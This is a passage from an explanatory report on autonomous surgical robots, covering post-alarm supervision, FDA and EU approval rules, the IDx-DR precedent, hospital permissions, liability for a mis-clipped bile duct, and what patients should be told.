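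Hospitals also need enough surgeons to carry out the rule. Watching 100 five-minute tasks takes about eight hours a week, which a department could probably manage. If the robot did two-hour operations alone, watching 100 of them would take 200 hours a week, or about five surgeons working full time. A hospital that had already cut those posts would have to cancel operations, and its managers would be under pressure to dismiss the alarm. Before surgeons stop supervising, the hospital should show that it can bring them back within a day, or agree to stop using the robot until it can.

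Once supervision is back, the next step depends on what investigators find. If they trace the errors to a camera in one hospital, a repair and a few weeks of close watching may be enough there. If engineers change the software, the robot goes back to silent testing, as it would after any update. If nobody finds a cause, the alarm may have been false, since with a limit of 4 even a robot at the acceptable 0.4% rate triggers one about every 50,000 operations. But the hospitals can't assume that, so the robot should stay under continuous watching until it has completed another 4,900 operations with no more than 12 serious errors.

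## Approval, hospital permission and liability

A robot that passed every stage of the plan for clipping the cystic duct would still need permission to work without a surgeon watching, and no single body can give it. A regulator decides whether the manufacturer may sell the robot, and for what stated use. Each hospital decides whether to use it, on which patients and with which staff. Laws on medical practice and insurers' conditions for payment determine whether a surgeon must be in the room. Even with all three permissions, it may be unclear who pays if the robot injures somebody.

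### How the United States approves a surgical robot

The FDA sorts medical devices by risk into class I (low), class II (moderate) and class III (high). The manufacturer of a class II device usually has to show only that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, a route called 510(k). If the risk is moderate but no such device exists, the manufacturer can file a De Novo request, which asks the FDA to create a new category. A class III device usually needs premarket approval (PMA), which requires the manufacturer to show directly that the device is safe and effective. Most surgical robots have come through the 510(k) route, which helps explain why only 19 of the 49 that Lee and colleagues counted had clinical testing data.

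Removing the surgeon makes equivalence harder to argue. The FDA's description of one category of soft-tissue robot refers to instruments "controlled by a qualified surgeon", which does not fit a robot that clips a duct by itself. Agler (2026), a deputy director of the FDA office that reviews surgical devices, warned developers in the presentation *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices* that adding autonomy may change a device's class, so that a class II device may need a PMA. SAGES, an American society of digestive and keyhole surgeons, complains more broadly in a white paper that the classes were designed for devices whose functions stay fixed.

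Autonomy does not always have this effect. Agler gives the example of Maestro, a robot that automatically moves the camera to keep an instrument in the centre of the picture. The FDA cleared it through the 510(k) route. If the camera drifts, it is a nuisance, but the surgeon can easily correct it.

Agler named six risks of autonomy and separately listed several kinds of test that could reduce them: human factors testing (which examines how people use the device), bench tests, animal and clinical studies, precision measurements, and algorithm validation. The table applies each risk to the cystic duct task and pairs it with a suitable test. The pairings and examples are illustrative.

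| Risk named by the FDA | Example | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| An error happens before the user can interrupt it | The blade closes half a second after it reaches the wrong duct | Bench test of the stop control, with surgeons' reaction times |
| The robot fails to adapt | Bleeding hides the duct | Animal study |
| The user defers to the machine (automation bias) | The surgeon approves a bad clip position because the robot proposed it | Simulator test with planted errors |
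| The user loses awareness of the situation | An on-call surgeon arrives without knowing which clips are in place | Timed handover in a simulator |
| The user rejects the automation | The surgeon keeps overruling correct plans | Count of needless interventions |
| The patient comes to harm | Bile leaks three days later | Clinical study with follow-up |

This is close to the list of tests a careful hospital would want, but it doesn't include sample sizes or pass marks. A manufacturer would have to work those out with the FDA. The manufacturer can ask for written comments before it submits anything, and normally gets them in about 70 days. It would also need the FDA's permission to test a high-risk robot on patients before approval.

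### The 2026 draft guidance and the December workshop

The FDA published draft guidance on robotically assisted surgical devices on 24 September 2026 (FDA, *CDRH New*, 2026). The 50-page document covers what manufacturers should submit, including information on the delay between the surgeon's hand and the instrument, control of the instrument's position, cybersecurity, clinical data and training (Kelly, *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*, 2026).

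The FDA's guidance covers robots under the direct control or supervision of a qualified practitioner and excludes autonomous and remotely operated ones, according to Medmarc's *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* (2026). The FDA adds that some recommendations may still be relevant to the excluded robots. A robot that worked with the surgeon on call would presumably be excluded. A robot that moves by itself while a surgeon watches is harder to classify, because it is supervised but also autonomous in the ordinary sense. Medmarc, an insurer, describes the covered robots as teleoperated, which suggests that the FDA had robots steered by a surgeon in mind.

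The FDA's draft guidance on robotic surgery devices may change. Industry and patient groups have asked the agency to limit the cybersecurity requirements and to answer questions about animal testing and simulation (RAPS, *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance*). Surgical robots are also among the agency's guidance priorities for fiscal year 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

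The FDA discussed the excluded robots at its workshop on 2 and 3 December 2026. FDA's *Evaluating Benefit-Risk in Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous or Remote Teleoperation Capabilities* (2026) describes the workshop as a forum for manufacturers, clinicians, patients and the public to discuss their experience with robots that interact with patients. The agency wanted to understand how people use these robots and to improve its evaluation of their benefits and risks. According to Medmarc, the programme covered terminology, technical questions and future policy. Since the FDA is still discussing terminology, it is probably some way from specifying how many operations a robot must complete without a serious error.

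### The precedent of IDx-DR

The FDA has already allowed software to replace a specialist's judgment in screening for diabetic eye disease. Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, and untreated damage can cause blindness. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina and reports whether the damage is more than mild. A family doctor's staff can take the photographs, and no clinician has to interpret them.

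Before the trial, the company set its standard. The system had to flag more than 85% of patients with the disease (sensitivity) and clear more than 82.5% of patients without it (specificity). The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. The operators had never photographed an eye before and received four hours of training. A professional photographer then took more detailed images of the same eyes, and three experienced readers graded them by majority vote without knowing the system's result.

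Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, which reproduces the FDA's summary, reports that among the 819 patients whom the researchers could fully analyse, the system flagged 173 of the 198 with the disease, a sensitivity of 87.4%. Its specificity was 89.5%. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* reports a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, after adjusting for the deliberate recruitment of patients with poorly controlled diabetes. The 95% confidence interval for the adjusted sensitivity is 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be below 85%. A surgical robot would have to meet a stricter rule if it were held to an upper bound on its error rate.

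IDx-DR missed about one diseased patient in eight, a smaller share than ophthalmologists miss on the same standard. Their average sensitivity ranges from 33% to 73%, according to Chief Healthcare Executive's *The Numbers Behind the First FDA-Approved Autonomous AI Diagnostic System*. The trial's principal investigator, Michael Abràmoff, had founded the company behind IDx-DR, so it was especially important that the readers were masked and the thresholds were set in advance.

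The FDA put IDx-DR, software that screens for diabetic retinopathy, in class II through the De Novo route and set conditions that would suit a surgical robot too. The authorisation covers one camera model and only adults not previously diagnosed with the disease. The company had to test whether its user training worked and specify in advance how large a software change would require a new submission. If the system can't produce a result, staff must retest the patient or refer them to a specialist.

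Several things made this trial much easier than a trial of unsupervised surgery. The readers could establish the right answer for almost every patient without affecting anyone's care, because any number of people can examine the same photograph, whereas no surgeon can cut the same duct again to find out what would have happened. Errors were also common enough to count. The software missed 25 cases among 819 patients, while a robot with a serious error rate of 0.4% would need about 6,250 operations to produce 25 serious errors. Finally, a patient whom the software wrongly clears can be tested again the next year, usually before losing any sight.

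Later developers could follow the same pattern. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) compared another system with expert readers in three studies of more than 1,200 patients. Surgery has no reading centre to supply the right answer, so the first developer of an unsupervised surgical robot will have to persuade the FDA to accept its test method as well as its results.

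### Competency tests and monitoring after release

The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI contains ideas for such a method. It would apply to a surgical robot only if the agency counted the robot's software as generative AI, which seems possible for successors to SRT-H. The paper sorts software by how much harm a wrong output could do and by how independently the software acts. Lenz lists four degrees of independence: giving information, directing an action, acting under a professional's supervision, and acting alone. A robot would move up a step on this scale when its surgeon stopped supervising, even if its software stayed the same.

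It isn't clear what would follow from that step. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA's paper doesn't relate its risk grid to device classes I, II and III or specify how much evidence each part of the grid requires.

The FDA is considering a pre-release competency assessment inspired by how doctors are trained and examined. The developer would test the device on standard tasks and then confirm the results in a clinical setting. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that the standard tasks could test whether software that acts in several steps plans and carries out those steps safely. Independent bodies might keep the test data and run part of the assessment. Keeping the data independent would be valuable for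 a surgical robot, because a manufacturer that had seen the test cases could train its software on them. But, as with proctored cases, a pass would be weaker evidence of competence for a robot than for a doctor.

The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz notes that the agency has suggested this for other devices but has been reluctant to do it. The approach suits software whose mistakes people can correct. By the time the shared chart for the cystic duct task detected a doubled error rate, about eight more patients than expected would have suffered a serious error, and monitoring could not undo their injuries. It would be safer to accept the extra uncertainty only while a surgeon supervises the robot, and to use the monitoring to decide whether the surgeon can stop supervising.

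All this is tentative, because the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is for discussion only and does not set out what evidence the agency expects. Covington notes that the FDA's first discussion paper on AI devices appeared in 2019 and the main guidance came years later. In the meantime, the agency made policy through individual decisions, such as its 2020 approval of the first plans for future software changes. It may well set the standard for unsupervised surgical robots in the same way, when it decides on the first one.

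### The European rules

A manufacturer in the European Union needs a CE mark, which shows that a device meets the Medical Device Regulation. For all but the lowest-risk devices, an independent company called a notified body checks the evidence first. Manufacturers usually rely on technical standards to show that they comply. The standard for surgical robots is IEC 80601-2-77, which in practice requires the control system to use feedback from sensors, according to the Johner Institute, a consultancy.

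In Europe, as in the United States, autonomy can raise a device's class. European law puts a treatment device in class III, the highest, if it contains a diagnostic function that largely determines how the device manages the patient, as in closed-loop systems and automatic defibrillators. A robot that identified the cystic duct from its camera and then cut it might fit this description, while one that cut where the surgeon had marked could more plausibly be placed in a lower class. Class III devices normally need a clinical investigation in patients.

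The EU's AI Act adds a duty of human oversight. It treats AI as high-risk if it is part of a medical device that a notified body has to check, which would include almost any autonomous surgical robot. Under Article 14, developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it safely. The hospital must assign oversight to someone with the necessary competence, training and authority.

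Article 14 allows oversight to vary with the risk, the setting and the degree of autonomy, and does not explicitly require a surgeon to stand at the table. A surgeon on call might be enough if the robot could hold a safe state until the surgeon arrived. Review after the operation would be much harder to justify, because the robot is no longer in use by then. A stop button is little help against a cut that takes half a second, so a developer might need to make the robot pause for approval before each cut.

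These duties do not yet apply to surgical robots. Amendments agreed in 2026 postponed their start date for AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. A robot on the market by then will be subject to the duties only if its design later changes significantly. In December 2025 the European Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most of the high-risk duties would no longer apply directly. Manufacturers therefore can't be sure that Article 14 will ever bind them in its present form, though the Medical Device Regulation already requires them to reduce the risks of their devices.

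### What a hospital has to decide

In the United States, a hospital checks a surgeon's licence and training (credentialing) and then lists the operations the surgeon may do there (privileging). It can't grant privileges to a robot, but it can grant a surgeon the privilege of supervising one, and should do so only after the surgeon has passed a rescue test.

A hospital committee would approve the robot separately from the regulator. The committee's permission should state the conditions under which the robot may operate, where the surgeon must be and who can order the robot out of use. If the regulator requires an on-call surgeon to be able to reach the operating room within two minutes, a hospital whose surgeons take six minutes at night should allow the robot only during the day. The committee should not include anyone whose department needs a high caseload to pay for the robot.

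The hospital also needs information from the manufacturer. Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical (2017) concerned a patient injured during a surgeon's first unproctored operation with a da Vinci robot. Intuitive argued that it had warned the surgeon, but Washington State's Supreme Court held that it also had a duty to warn the hospital, which had bought the robot and decided who could use it. A hospital that lets surgeons leave the room would also be deciding when the robot can operate without them there.

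The FDA regulates devices and generally does not regulate how doctors practise, so doctors may often use a device in ways that its label doesn't mention. But if a hospital let surgeons leave a robot that the FDA had cleared only for supervised use, and a patient were injured, the instruction to keep watching would be powerful evidence against the hospital.

Licensing and payment rules could still require a surgeon. American states allow only licensed people to practise medicine, and it is unclear under their laws whether a robot that cuts a duct alone is practising medicine. Utah had to set up a special legal arrangement before an AI could prescribe acne cream. Medicare pays a teaching surgeon for a trainee's operation only if the surgeon is there for the key parts and immediately available for the rest. If insurers treated a robot like a trainee, clipping and cutting the duct would almost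 certainly count as a key part, and a surgeon who left during it would lose the fee.

### One injury and three positions for the surgeon

Suppose a surgeon correctly marks the cystic duct on the screen. The tissue shifts, the robot loses track of the mark without raising an alarm, and it puts its clips on the main bile duct. Fifteen seconds later it cuts between them. The patient needs major reconstructive surgery and sues.

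The patient could bring a negligence claim against the surgeon or the hospital, arguing that a failure to take reasonable care caused the injury. A hospital can be liable for its employees' negligence and for its own failures in training, staffing or maintenance. In a product liability claim against the manufacturer, the patient must show that the robot's design, manufacture or warnings were defective, but in many places doesn't have to prove carelessness. The details vary between countries and American states, and no court seems to have ruled on an unsupervised surgical robot, so the table lists the questions that would probably decide each claim.

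| Claim against | Surgeon watching | Surgeon on call | No surgeon available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | Would a careful surgeon have seen the misplaced clips and stopped the robot in time? | Was this patient suitable for the robot? | Was it reasonable to choose the robot for this patient? |
| Hospital | Did it train the surgeon properly, and does it employ them? | Could the staff in the room recognise the error and stop the robot? | Did it have good evidence for leaving the robot alone? |
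| Manufacturer | Should the robot have stopped when it lost the mark? | Should it also have called the surgeon? | Should the company have sold it for use without a supervisor? |

If a supervised robot clips the wrong duct and waits 15 seconds before cutting it, the patient has a fairly strong claim against the surgeon, who had time to notice the mistake and press stop. The claim would be weak if the robot cut half a second after placing the clips. In either case, the manufacturer can argue that the surgeon was the final safeguard. It loses that argument once it sells the robot for use without a supervising surgeon, which may be why companies often use phrases like "surgeon-guided".

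Nobody can reasonably blame an on-call surgeon for missing something the hospital had told them they did not need to watch. Any dispute is then about earlier decisions, such as whether the patient had one of the excluded anatomies. If no surgeon is on call, most of the case is against the hospital and the manufacturer.

The catch rate would matter in court as evidence of causation. In an ordinary negligence case, the patient has to show that proper care would more likely than not have prevented the injury. If watching surgeons stopped 70% of errors like this one in simulator tests, the patient could argue that the surgeon's absence caused the harm. If they stopped only 30%, the hospital could reply that the duct would probably have been cut anyway, though some American states allow compensation for losing a smaller chance of a good outcome. If the hospital had never measured its surgeons'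 catch rate, both sides would have to rely on expert opinion.

The approval route also affects whether an injured patient can sue the manufacturer. In Riegel v. Medtronic (2008), the US Supreme Court held that premarket approval (PMA) shields a manufacturer from many claims under state law, although a patient may still be able to sue if the company broke FDA rules. 510(k) clearance usually gives much less protection. So if autonomy moves a robot into class III and it needs a PMA, the manufacturer has to produce better evidence but may become harder to sue. Suppose a jury values an injury at $1 million and holds the manufacturer 60% responsible, the hospital 25% and the surgeon 15%. If a PMA blocked the claim against the manufacturer, and the hospital and surgeon each paid only their own share, the patient would receive $400,000.

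A new EU directive on product liability will make it easier for patients injured by a robot to hold its manufacturer liable. It applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026 and explicitly treats software as a product. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect when the technology makes one excessively difficult to prove. Without these powers, a patient would have trouble showing why a robot lost track of a mark, since the manufacturer holds the records and understands the software.

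The manufacturer of a surgical robot could also accept liability by contract, as the maker of IDx-DR does in place of the clinicians who use it. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls this "an innovative but exceptional arrangement". If a robot seriously injured 0.4% of patients and the average compensation was $500,000, the manufacturer's cost would be $2,000 per operation. Halving the injury rate would save it $1,000 per operation, which would give it a direct reason to make the robot safer. The contract should still require the hospital to keep within the operating conditions, and the patient should remain free to sue whoever was at fault.

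### What the patient should be told

Patients can't consent to an unsupervised robot if they assume that a surgeon will be watching it. All 50 of the patients interviewed at Vanderbilt expected the surgeon to be physically present, so a consent form that merely mentions "robotic surgery" would mislead most people. The surgeon should tell the patient beforehand:

- which steps the robot will do by itself, and who will do the rest
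- where the surgeon will be, and how long it would take them to reach the table
- how many similar patients the robot has treated under the same kind of supervision, and how many it seriously injured
- what results the hospital gets when a surgeon watches the robot or does the task by hand
- what the robot does if it gets into trouble, including errors that it may not notice
- whether the operation is part of a trial, and who would be responsible for an injury

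Numbers of patients are easier to understand than percentages. In the earlier example, the surgeon would say that about 30 in 1,000 patients are seriously injured when the robot works alone, compared with 18 when a surgeon watches. If the robot has treated only 100 patients alone and injured none, the surgeon should add that the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 100. Saying only "no injuries so far" would be accurate but would give most patients too much confidence.

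In 2006 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that a doctor who uses a new method before its risks are fully understood must tell the patient that unknown risks can't be ruled out. The case concerned the hip robot ROBODOC. A patient who had suffered nerve damage argued that the doctors had not explained the dangers of the new method. The patient still lost, because the doctors had disclosed the risk of nerve damage.

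The patient also needs a real alternative. If refusing the robot means waiting an extra six months, the surgeon should say so, and the hospital should try to shorten the wait. Consent does not excuse negligence. A patient who agrees to have the surgeon two minutes away has not agreed to one who is busy with another operation and can't come.
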